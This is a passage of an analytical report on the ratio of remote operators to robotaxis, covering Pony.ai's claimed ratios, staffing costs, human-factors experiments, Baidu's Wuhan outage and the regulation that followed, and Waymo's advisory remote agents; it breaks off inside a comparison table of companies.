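These changes make the staffing limit more expensive for the companies. At a ratio of 1:3, ten cars need four officers on duty, and a daytime-only service can manage with one shift. A thousand cars running day and night need 334 officers on each of three shifts. Expanding the fleet or the operating hours raises the wage bill unless each officer can also supervise more cars.

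## The ratios companies report and what they save

Pony.ai told investors that each of its remote assistants oversaw three cars in early 2024 and as many as 20 a year later. It then set a target of 30 for the end of 2025, but in September 2026 it said only that its technology could support 1:30. If an assistant costs 300 yuan per shift, remote staffing costs 250 yuan per car per day at three cars per assistant and 37.5 yuan at 20. Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou were each earning about 300 yuan a day when the company announced that they had broken even. Breaking even would have been very hard with only three cars per assistant.

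### Pony.ai's figures, 2024 to 2026

On Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), held in May, chief executive James Peng gave the ratio as "up to 20" and said one assistant "can effectively monitor 20 vehicles". Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, said the company's technology allowed a ratio of 1:20, compared with 1:3 a year earlier.

Lou gave two examples of work that people no longer had to do. The cars could recognise traffic police hand signals, and staff did not need to confirm the passengers' status or inspect the cabin at each pick-up and drop-off. The second change could save a lot of time. A car that completes 23 trips a day has 46 pick-ups and drop-offs, so an assistant's post covering 20 such cars would otherwise require a check about every minute and a half, day and night.

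Pony.ai had only 270 robotaxis at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. With every car on the road, that fleet would need 90 remote operators on duty at a ratio of 1:3 and 14 at 1:20. By September 2026 the fleet was about ten times as large, with 2,768 cars, but at 1:30 it would need 93 operators, about as many as the 2024 fleet at 1:3.

Peng announced the target of 30 in August 2025, on the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). In November, on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Lou said that Pony.ai was "on track" to reach it by the end of the year. The next call, the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), took place in March 2026, after the deadline. Lou mentioned more efficient remote assistance but gave no ratio.

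Pony.ai was more specific with Chinese reporters that September, 虎嗅网 reported. It said each assistant had about 20 cars when the Guangzhou service broke even in November 2025, and that its "technical capability" now allowed 1:30. The summary at the top of the article omits that qualification and describes the ratio as having improved from 1:20 to 1:30. The best-supported figure for daily practice is therefore 20 cars per assistant, in one city in late 2025.

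Pony.ai has also given a staffing figure that is easy to confuse with 1:30. In August 2026 an analyst asked Lou how the company had improved remote assistance, vehicle use, charging and maintenance. According to Pony.ai's Chinese transcript, *2026 年第二季度财报会议实录* (2026), Lou spoke mainly about depots, where the cars find chargers and park by themselves, and said that 100 robotaxis needed only three operations staff, or one for every 33 cars. At 1:30, 100 cars would need more than three remote assistants, leaving nobody to clean or charge them. Either the three are all ground staff, or each assistant now has far more than 30 cars. 虎嗅网 noted in November that Pony.ai had not fully explained whether the three include remote assistants.

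| Date of statement | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1:3 in early 2024 | Achieved, according to the company a year later |
| May 2025 | "Up to" 1:20 | Achieved, though partly worded as a capability |
| August 2025 | 1:30 by the end of the year | Planned |
| November 2025 | 1:30 by the end of the year | Planned, "on track" |
| August 2026 | Three operations staff per 100 cars | Presented as current practice, but unclear whether it includes remote staff |
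| September 2026 | About 1:20 in Guangzhou in November 2025 | Achieved |
| September 2026 | 1:30 | Technical capability |

### Baidu, WeRide and a delivery company

Pony.ai's figures may not be typical of the industry. Baidu and WeRide have both said that one person can support several cars, but neither statement includes a number to compare with 1:20. Either company may have given one elsewhere.

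Neolix (新石器), which runs about 27,000 driverless delivery vehicles, reports a much higher ratio. Its chief executive, Yu Enyuan, told reporters that the company had about one person for every 50 vehicles and that more than 100 vehicles per person would be close to ideal, according to an article published by 虎嗅网. The article doesn't explain which staff the ratio covers. Delivery vehicles also have no passengers who could fall ill, press a help button or get stranded on an expressway. Neolix's ratio is a poor guide to what would be safe for a taxi, but it suggests that robotaxi companies are unlikely to stop at a target of 30 vehicles per person.

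### What the ratio counts

Peng spoke of assistants who monitor 20 cars, while Lou said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that assistance begins only when a car requests it. These descriptions could refer to different jobs. An assistant might have the same 20 cars on screen for a whole shift, or might belong to a pool that answers whichever car calls next. In a pool, 1:20 would be the overall ratio of assistants to cars, and there might be nobody watching a particular car when something went wrong.

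Pony.ai doesn't say whether its 1:20 ratio counts only the assistants on duty or all those it employs, though the word "monitor" suggests those on duty. It has run its services in Guangzhou and Shenzhen around the clock since mid-2025, so if the ratio included everyone on three shifts, there would be at least 60 cars for each assistant on duty.

The ratio also may not cover the whole fleet. "Up to 20" normally describes the best case, and the later figure of about 20 is for Guangzhou only. A few cars under a strict local rule can lower the average a lot. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, 100 in Shanghai at three per officer and 900 elsewhere at 30 per officer. It needs 34 officers for Shanghai and 30 for the other cars, so it averages fewer than 16 cars per officer but could still truthfully advertise "up to 30".

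The ratio excludes field staff, who charge, clean and repair the cars, since Pony.ai lists ground support as a separate cost. According to 虎嗅网, the company says one ground worker can charge, clean and check dozens of cars in an hour.

Pony.ai had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025, according to company figures cited by 虎嗅网. Its fleet then had between 1,000 and 1,446 robotaxis, so it employed 33 to 48 operations staff per 100 robotaxis. This does not disprove the claim of three per 100, because the 481 people work different shifts and the company also runs trucks and foreign services. But it does show that a ratio for one job is a poor guide to the total number of people who run a driverless fleet.

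### What remote staff cost per car

The daily cost of remote staff for one car is the number of shifts, multiplied by the cost of one officer's shift and divided by the number of cars per officer:

**cost per car per day = shifts × cost per shift ÷ N**

A service that runs 20 hours a day needs 2.5 eight-hour shifts. At an illustrative 300 yuan per shift, each console costs 750 yuan a day to staff.

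The wage is the least certain part of the calculation. The closest evidence is the pay of the Baidu test-car operator in Wuhan, roughly 200 to 300 yuan a day. Remote officers may earn more, and the employer also pays for insurance and training. At 200 yuan per shift, the costs in the table would be a third lower, but going from three cars per officer to 20 would still cut the cost by 85%, whatever the wage.

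| Cars per officer | Officers on duty for 1,000 cars | Cost per car per day | Share of Guangzhou revenue (299 yuan) | Share of Shenzhen revenue (338 yuan) | Share of Shenzhen's record day (394 yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 yuan | 251% | 222% | 190% |
| 3 | 334 | 250 yuan | 84% | 74% | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 75 yuan | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| 20 | 50 | 37.5 yuan | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 30 | 34 | 25 yuan | 8% | 7% | 6% |

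The revenue figures are Pony.ai's daily averages per car, after discounts and refunds. The Guangzhou figure covers two weeks in November 2025, and the Shenzhen figure covers about a month to the end of February 2026. The 394 yuan is from a single day, 22 March 2026, which *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* calls the "record peak day". It is useful as an upper limit but not as a basis for planning staffing.

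At one officer per car, the starting ratio in Shanghai and Hangzhou, remote staff would cost about twice as much as a car earned even on the record day. A company can run such a service to build a safety record, but it will lose money on every car. At three cars per officer, remote staff would cost about 11 of the 13 yuan that an average trip in Guangzhou brought in, compared with less than 2 yuan at 20 cars per officer.

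Companies save the most by going from three cars per officer to ten, which saves 175 yuan per car per day. Going from ten to 20 saves another 37.5 yuan. Going from 20 to 30, which Pony.ai has promoted since August 2025, saves only 12.5 yuan more, less than the fare for one trip. A regulator who allowed ten cars per officer would therefore let companies save more than three quarters of what they could by going from three to 30. The commercial case for going beyond 20 is fairly weak unless wages rise or the fleet becomes very large.

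### What Pony.ai's break-even includes

Pony.ai says that the "unit economics" of its newest, seventh-generation cars broke even in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. This means that the fares from an average car of that generation covered the direct costs of running it.

A Citi analyst asked on the November call about the assumptions behind the Guangzhou result, including fares, operating hours and the remote ratio. Leo Wang, Pony.ai's chief financial officer, said the result included the costs of depreciating the car over six years, charging, remote assistants, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network fees. He gave no operating hours and no amount for any of the costs, so outsiders can't check the total. On the ratio, he said only that the company was on track for 1:30.

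A rough calculation shows how much a car's daily margin depends on the ratio. Baidu says its current robotaxi costs less than US$30,000 to make, or about 200,000 yuan. If a Pony.ai car cost 200,000 yuan, its depreciation over six years would be about 91 yuan a day. At a ratio of 1:3, depreciation and remote staff would together cost 341 yuan a day, more than the 299 yuan the car earned, even before electricity and other costs. At 1:20, they would cost about 129 yuan, leaving 170 yuan for everything else. Even if officers cost only 200 yuan per shift, a ratio of 1:3 would leave only about 41 yuan for other costs.

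If Pony.ai's claim is accurate, either its assistants in Guangzhou must have had many more than three cars each, or the company calculated the result with a ratio it had not yet put into practice. The company later said the ratio was about 20 cars per assistant at the time, which supports the first explanation.

The break-even results also have weaknesses unrelated to staffing. The two-week period was short and came just after the new cars entered service, when some passengers may have been trying them out of curiosity. The Shenzhen month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when Pony.ai reported a surge in demand. The six-year depreciation period may be slightly too long. Pony.ai designed its driving equipment to last 600,000 kilometres, and Lou has said that a typical ride-hailing car covers about 300 kilometres a day. At that rate, a robotaxi would reach that distance after about five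 and a half years.

Pony.ai's insurance premium for a seventh-generation car has fallen to about 40% of that for a taxi with a driver, from about 50% in 2025, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. The company was giving each assistant more cars during this time, and insurers evidently did not see a rise in claims serious enough to charge more. This is mildly reassuring about safety, though premiums also depend on the driving software, the districts served and competition between insurers.

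A company that breaks even on each car is still far from making a profit. The per-car calculation leaves out research at headquarters, the cost of launching in new cities and expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai had a gross profit of US$7.9 million and operating expenses of US$76.6 million. WeRide also lost money that quarter, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (红星资本局, 2026).

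Employing fewer remote operators can close only a small part of that gap. If all 2,768 of Pony.ai's robotaxis had been in service, a ratio of 1:20 would have saved about 54 million yuan over the quarter compared with 1:3, while the company's adjusted operating loss was 391 million yuan. The ratio matters more for persuading partners to buy cars, because a taxi company that owns robotaxis cares about what each one earns and does not pay for Pony.ai's research.

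### How 1:20 could fit a limit of three

The simplest explanation is that the national limit, which seems to cover only nationally approved models, does not apply to cars in demonstration services. Pony.ai's filing for the third quarter of 2026 describes its permit for central Guangzhou as a demonstration-operation permit and uses the same term for its service in Shanghai's Pudong district. The company also advertises 20 vehicles per operator to investors in the United States, which would be a strange risk if it believed it was bound by a limit of three.

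Guangzhou could still have set a ratio of 20 cars per assistant in Pony.ai's permit, or the permit could set no number and leave staffing to the company's safety plan. Pony.ai did not describe these terms on its calls, so it is unclear which applies. Special approval in Hangzhou, whose rules set no upper limit, can't explain the 1:20 claim, because Pony.ai entered that city only in March 2026. Shanghai's draft rules would not permit that ratio, since they allow at most three cars per assistant.

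Job titles might also explain why the two numbers differ. Pony.ai calls its staff "remote assistants", while the rules concern remote safety officers. The company could in theory employ a second team of safety officers at 1:3 and leave them out of its ratio. But that team would cost about 250 yuan per car per day, and the Guangzhou service could not have broken even if the company had counted that cost. The title could still matter if officials accept that the rule does not cover people who only give guidance. There is no evidence that they have, and Chinese reporters use both titles for the same Pony.ai staff.

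Pony.ai may also have been reporting how many cars one person can monitor with its system, while assigning fewer in practice. Much of its wording, such as "up to", "can effectively monitor" and "technical capability", allows for this. This is the most likely explanation for 1:30. It explains 1:20 less well, because the company has also claimed lower costs from that ratio, and a higher ratio saves money only when fewer people are on duty.

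Pony.ai's operations abroad do not explain its ratio. When it announced 1:20 in May 2025, its foreign robotaxi work consisted mainly of road tests and plans with partners. Its first fully driverless passenger trial in Europe, in Zagreb, did not begin until September 2026. The later figure of about 20 refers only to Guangzhou.

The most likely account is that Pony.ai assigned about 20 cars to each assistant in Guangzhou, under a demonstration permit that the national limit did not cover. The permit's staffing terms and one week of shift records would confirm or refute this.

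## How many cars one person can handle

One person can probably watch about five to seven cars continuously, the range in which volunteers did best in a 2025 British experiment. Someone who only answers requests for help might handle 20 or 30, if requests are rare and seldom overlap. These figures don't help much in explaining what happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped together and probably lost their link to their remote operators.

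### Watching cars and answering requests

An officer who watches several cars continuously has to divide their attention. Each car gets 20 minutes of attention an hour if there are three cars, three minutes if there are 20, and two minutes if there are 30. If every look lasts two seconds, the officer returns to a given car every six seconds with three cars, every 40 seconds with 20, and every minute with 30. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 40 seconds, so an officer with 20 cars misses most of what happens on the road.

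An officer who waits for cars to ask for help has a different workload, which depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes:

**share of time busy = N × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes.

| Cars per officer | Time between looks at one car | Share of time busy, two-minute requests | Share of time busy, five-minute requests |
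|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 seconds | 5% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 40 seconds | 33% | 83% |
| 30 | 60 seconds | 50% | 125% |

Even with 30 cars, the officer is free half the time if each request takes two minutes, but if each takes five, requests arrive faster than one person can handle them and the queue keeps growing.

These inputs are illustrative, since none of the three companies publishes its own. The closest evidence comes from Wong's article for the business site KrASIA, *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. A former Pony.ai safety operator, identified by the pseudonym Sun Jian, told Wong that a test car in 2021 might need five or six takeovers a day. Over a ten-hour day, that is about one every two hours. Pony.ai's cars now pass parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks without remote help, so they should need help with driving less often. But the remote assistants also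 spend time phoning passengers about unfastened seat belts, badly closed doors and forgotten earphones.

Average workload also doesn't show how long cars wait for help. If requests arrive at random, each takes two minutes to resolve and the officer works alone, the average wait is a couple of seconds at 1:3, just under half a minute at 1:20 and just under a minute at 1:30. Waits are much shorter when officers share the work. If ten officers jointly serve 200 cars, each is still busy a third of the time, but all ten are occupied for only about one in 400 new requests. With 300 cars, this rises to about one in 28. A large company can therefore assign more cars to each officer than a small one can with the same waiting times, as long as the requests are independent of one another.

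*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, a theoretical paper from 2021, contains a similar calculation for cars that need a person whenever they join a motorway. It assumes one merge per 18-minute trip and one minute of supervision per merge. One supervisor could then serve 18 cars, or up to 52 if only a third of the driving is on such roads. Both numbers are ceilings, because the supervisor would have no gap between merges. In practice, two cars would sometimes merge at once, and a car on a slip road can't wait for help the way a car stopped behind a row of cones can.

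Companies can also lower the workload by making their cars request help less often, but this is not always an improvement. Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that counting requests can reduce safety if staff feel pressure to keep the number down. A car that doesn't request help when it should may do something dangerous, and until it does, its low request count will make it look efficient.

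### An experiment on watching three to nine cars

Earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles or robots per person, partly because many experiments mixed watching with helping. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested watching alone. At Coventry University, 24 people monitored simulated cars driving around a suburban area modelled on the city. They only had to decide whether a car needed help and, if it did, assign it to an imaginary remote operator before going on watching the rest.

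In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each, with one video per car on a 50-inch screen. Beside each video, a timer showed how long the car had been stationary and a message explained why. The cars often stopped, typically for about 20 seconds. Roughly once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to call for help.

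Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) found that participants were most aware of what was going on when they watched five cars, and that they monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the cars did not need. The average response took 13 seconds.

The paper's abstract describes short surges to nine cars as manageable "without significant performance degradation", but the university's press release reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The abstract may mean that the drop was too small to be statistically significant with 24 people, though it could still be harmful. The peer-reviewed wording deserves more weight, but nine is near the limit of what the experiment supports.

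The experiment doesn't show that 1:3 is too strict, even though people did worse with three cars than with five. Their main error with three was calling for help too often, which wastes an operator's time but is much less dangerous than missing a car in trouble. The trials also lasted only 15 minutes, so they can't show which fleet size is best in the seventh hour of a shift, when a person who was over-alert at the start may be bored and slow.

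The experiment doesn't rule out 1:20 either. Nobody watched more than nine cars, but those nine made about 54 tempting stops an hour. Twenty cars that each ask for help once every two hours produce only ten requests an hour, fewer than the 18 from the smallest fleet tested. An officer with 20 such cars and a reliable alarm could have an easier job than a participant with three, but without the alarm the officer would have more than twice as many pictures to watch as any participant did.

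Much therefore depends on whether the cars detect their own problems. Participants helped a simulated car 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Most of the cars that sent no request needed no help, so the second figure is not a rate of missed emergencies. But it suggests that people largely follow the car's signals, and that a stuck car which reports "stopped in congestion" may stay stuck for some time.

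Over half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. The participants couldn't see inside the cars, and the longer a car stood still, the more they suspected a fault. Better information about passengers would have prevented some of these interventions. This finding makes Pony.ai's account of its progress more plausible, because the company says its staff no longer have to confirm each pick-up and drop-off.

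### Experiments on helping several cars

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) studied remote assistance rather than remote driving, since the simulated cars handled braking and collision avoidance themselves. In a situation much like the coned-off lane, the cars approached roadworks on a three-lane road and requested a route through. The 23 participants received one to four requests at once and had 120 seconds to resolve them all.

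The participants used three methods: choosing one of several paths the car suggested, clicking a series of points for it to follow, or drawing the whole path with the mouse. Their workload, on a 20-point questionnaire scale, rose with every extra request:

| Simultaneous requests | Average reported workload |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 8.85 |
| 4 | 9.54 |

They also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. The method mattered about as much as the number of cars. Choosing a suggested path scored 6.06 on average across trials, compared with 9.74 for drawing one. Missed requests rose especially sharply when people drew paths for four cars. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate.

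The range from the experiment counts cars that need help at the same moment, so it doesn't directly support the national limit of three, which covers every car an officer is responsible for. At the illustrative rates above, an officer with 20 cars would seldom have more than three requests open at once. The advantage of the strict rule is that an officer with three cars could never have more than three, whatever went wrong.

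The results probably overstate how well remote assistance works in some ways. There was no network delay, and the volunteers were fresh and averaged 24 years old. But they had no experience of the work, whereas Pony.ai trains its assistants for about a month and then, according to Wong, has them work for about six months under one-to-one supervision. Trained staff may well manage four requests better than the volunteers did, though they would also face unfamiliar problems, and the experiment tested only one.

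There is less evidence on remote driving. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped in five events, two of which required them to drive with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants complained that they couldn't see all around the truck and didn't know when it would be able to take over again. Returning control to the vehicle is also the step that Baidu has documented least. Colley and colleagues also cite research by Mary Cummings and others, who consider it unsafe to ask a remote person to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. Taking over is safer when the car is moving at under ten miles an hour or has already pulled over.

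An officer driving one car can't watch the others, so *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) assigns the two tasks to different roles. A fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to a remote operator, who deals with only one at a time. The paper cites earlier researchers who argue that nobody can do both at once, because understanding a new situation while keeping track of a fleet takes too much effort. It accepts that one person could in theory hold both roles.

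Other duties also slow remote assistants down. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), Schrank, Walocha and colleagues gave participants a second task while they resolved three routine problems with automated vehicles. Participants reacted to new alerts as quickly as they did without the second task, but took longer to resolve the problems. The researchers doubted that remote operators should have any additional tasks. Pony.ai's assistants both guide cars and phone passengers, so their response times could look good even if cars waited longer for a solution.

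No experiment described here tested a ratio of 1:20 over a whole shift. In NC State (2026), a researcher named Feng says it is still an open question how many vehicles one operator can safely monitor, and for how long. The review article *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026) notes that some commercial models propose more than 30 vehicles per operator and describes a widening gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate. Companies could do a lot to close that gap by publishing records from their years of real shifts, since the researchers' evidence comes from 15-minute simulations.

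### When many cars stop together

All the workload figures so far assume that cars get into trouble independently, but a storm, a power cut or a software fault can stop many at once. If 100 cars stop together and each needs two minutes of help, the officers have 200 minutes of work. With one officer for every three cars, 34 officers finish in about six minutes. With one for every 20, an officer who had been busy a third of the time has 20 calls waiting, and the five officers need 40 minutes to clear them all. With one for every 30, four officers need 50 minutes.

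The size of the rest of the fleet matters too. If the 100 stopped cars belong to a fleet of 1,000 and all 50 officers on duty can help, the officers need only four minutes. A high ratio is therefore most dangerous when a failure stops the whole fleet. Koopman argues that companies need a way to add remote staff quickly for such events, since dozens of cars waiting for help could block ambulances and fire engines during an emergency.

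Requests from passengers can surge even when no car has failed. In May 2026, Pony.ai's cars made about 3,000 peak-time trips over four nights, carrying crowds away from a series of pop concerts in Guangzhou's Nansha district. Many passengers were in a robotaxi for the first time and pressed the customer service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change the destination. These requests all came within the same few hours, though the driving may have been easy.

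### A hailstorm in Beijing

Wong also gives the best account of remote staff handling a real emergency in China. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. A remote assistant, identified by the pseudonym Yu Fei, checked that each car had stopped safely and called the passengers still inside. This went on for several hours, which Yu described as "tense and incredibly busy".

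The cars handled the urgent part without help and stayed connected. The remaining work was slow because talking to a worried passenger may take longer than instructing a car. If each car took five minutes, an assistant would need 100 minutes to attend to 20 cars, compared with 15 minutes for three. Wong doesn't say how many cars stopped during the storm or how many assistants were on duty, so the account can't confirm any ratio. Pony.ai also supplied photographs for the article and may have arranged the interviews. Still, the account fits the company's description of its method.

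### The Wuhan outage

Apollo Go cars in Wuhan began stopping at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Estimates of how many stopped range from 80 to more than 100, and it is unclear when the last one moved. The passenger whose trip took nearly two hours, surnamed Lu, was speaking at about 10:40 p.m., according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, so the disruption lasted at least an hour and 40 minutes.

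A police officer said in a Reuters report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic and phoned the police instead. Reaching Baidu seems to have depended on luck. FintecDaily (2026), in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*, quotes one passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached customer service in well under half a minute. The passenger was told there was a network fault, was promised a refund, and left the car.

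Lu had a much worse experience. A video he supplied showed the car repeatedly cutting off his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen, and he eventually got through on an ordinary phone hotline. Lu called the SOS system useless, although Wang reported that his own car left the main carriageway after the system responded. The ifeng column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes a passenger whom traffic police had to rescue after nearly two hours trapped in a car. The SOS system may have failed at first and worked later, but the conflicting accounts make it much less certain that the button reaches someone who can move the car.

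None of these accounts describes what Baidu's remote safety officers saw or did. Customer service staff could talk to some passengers, and other Baidu employees went to the cars, as did police and transport officials. Nobody has reported a remote safety officer driving a car out of the traffic.

A ratio of one officer to 20 cars is unlikely to explain the delay. Caixin Global puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars. If 1,000 were on the road, 50 officers could have given 100 stopped cars two minutes of help each within four minutes. Even if only 300 were running, 15 officers would have needed 14 minutes. A wait of nearly two hours suggests that the officers couldn't reach the cars, that each car needed far more than two minutes, or that Baidu had far fewer officers on duty than a 1:20 ratio requires.

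The ifeng column supports the first explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the minimal risk manoeuvre and stopped them where they were. But the column is commentary and gives no source for this. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that officials would publish their findings, yet by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily.

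If the link did fail, one officer per car would have helped no more than one for every 20. A second link, which Shanghai's draft rules require, would have helped. So would cars able to leave the traffic lane by themselves, or enough field staff to reach a hundred cars.

### What regulators changed

Officials responded by pausing permits and ordering inspections. On 14 April 2026, departments of the industry, public security and transport ministries met to discuss road tests and demonstrations, and told local authorities to inspect their own programmes, supervise safety more closely and improve their emergency response, according to CGTN (2026).

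The pause became public two weeks later through a Bloomberg report, reproduced in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities, and that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended during the investigation. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

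This was at least the second pause in permits linked to Baidu in Wuhan. Regulators had frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. That freeze was unrelated to any technical fault, so a halt in permits is not always a judgement about safety.

Permits were available again by late July, after a pause of about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported the end of the suspension on 23 July. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, had received a test permit in Shenzhen.

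No staffing rule appears in any of these accounts. The ministries did not lower the number of cars per officer or publicly ask companies how many officers had been on duty. This is reasonable if the connection was the problem, because hiring more officers would have cost the companies a great deal without reconnecting any cars. But without a published investigation, outsiders can't tell whether having too few officers made the delay worse once the connection came back.

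The new mandatory safety standard may do more to prevent a repeat. According to the ifeng column, the version submitted for approval in June required the driving system to choose a reasonable response on its own if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. 殷浩楠 and 龚梦泽 (2026), in the China Securities Journal, describe the published standard more generally, saying it requires manufacturers to explain how a system handles extreme conditions and situations beyond its abilities.

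Even if the June wording survived, "reasonable" is open to interpretation. A car that stops in the middle lane of an expressway has chosen a response by itself, but few passengers would consider it safe. The standard may also not apply to robotaxis that run under the testing and demonstration rules. The column also does not show that the outage prompted the requirement.

In Wuhan, most of Baidu's cars sat under covers in remote car parks in early summer. In August, passengers began to see them again in the economic development zone and the outlying district of Caidian. People in the zone could complete trips, but users in Caidian who ordered a car waited a long time without getting one. Baidu had begun with quieter roads away from the centre, where a stopped car would block less traffic than it had on the Third Ring Road.

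## How the American approach differs

Most American robotaxi companies do not let remote staff drive their cars. Federal and California rules do not limit how many cars one person may help. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, had about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43. China's national limit of three cars per operator would require 1,000 agents for a fleet that size.

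Much of the public information about American remote staff comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven developers of automated vehicles. His office published their replies together, starting with a letter from Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. On 4 February, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, confirmed at a Senate hearing that people help the company's cars through difficult situations and that some of them work in the Philippines. Some people treated this as a damaging admission. Miller (2026) rejects that reaction in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*.

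### How a Waymo agent gives advice

Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a car's software sends a question, rather than watching a particular car or group of cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey describes requests ranging from simple checks, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean, to harder tasks, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents have to pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it.

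At the coned-off lane, a Waymo car would stay in control of its driving while it waited for an agent's answer. It might solve the problem before the agent replied, which Waymo says happens with the vast majority of requests. Otherwise, the agent could suggest a path across the solid line. The software would check that path against current sensor data, then follow it, wait for the oncoming van to pass, or reject it. The exchange typically takes seconds, after which the agent returns to the pool.

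In a video Waymo published, a remote agent suggested a route, but the software held the car back because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

This check does not catch every mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The car's sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent says, but the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something it cannot determine itself. Waymo's check is probably much better at stopping a dangerous route than at correcting a mistaken description of the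 scene.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two Philippine cities. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 agents on duty include a US-based team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

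The ratio of one agent to 43 cars compares agents on duty with the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked. If 2,100 of the cars were on the road, the ratio would be 1:30, the same as Pony.ai's target. Waymo refused to give Markey its ratio, calling it confidential, although it published both numbers needed for the 1:43 estimate.

Waymo's other figures set a limit on how much human help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each trip. People cannot be secretly driving the cars for most of their journeys, though they could still be helping on a large share of trips.

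All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests would reveal little, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. It could instead publish the number that agents answered. Motional, another of the seven, did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. That suggests its software now handles scenes like the roadworks much better, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

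### Exceptions to "advisory-only"

Peña told Markey at the hearing that Waymo's agents "do not remotely drive the vehicles", The Blaze reported. This is accurate for normal service, but one Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained US agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour (3 km/h) until it is out of the lane. The agent can use only fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

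Tesla allows its remote operators considerably more control. It has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, and its operators normally answer requests, change a car's route or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If all else fails, they can drive the car directly, at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). In its letter, Tesla says in one place that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and in another that it must be stationary. Under either rule, an operator cannot take control of a car in moving traffic. The car's software must also grant access, after checks on the connection and the vehicle.

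Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its remote staff do not drive its cars. They can see and hear what the car's system detects and see its planned actions, then describe the scene or suggest a path. Zoox gives no speed limit for remote driving because its staff have no direct control. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also told Senator Markey that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they are specific, and giving a senator a false answer would be a considerable risk.

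| Company | Direct remote movement | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | None | None |
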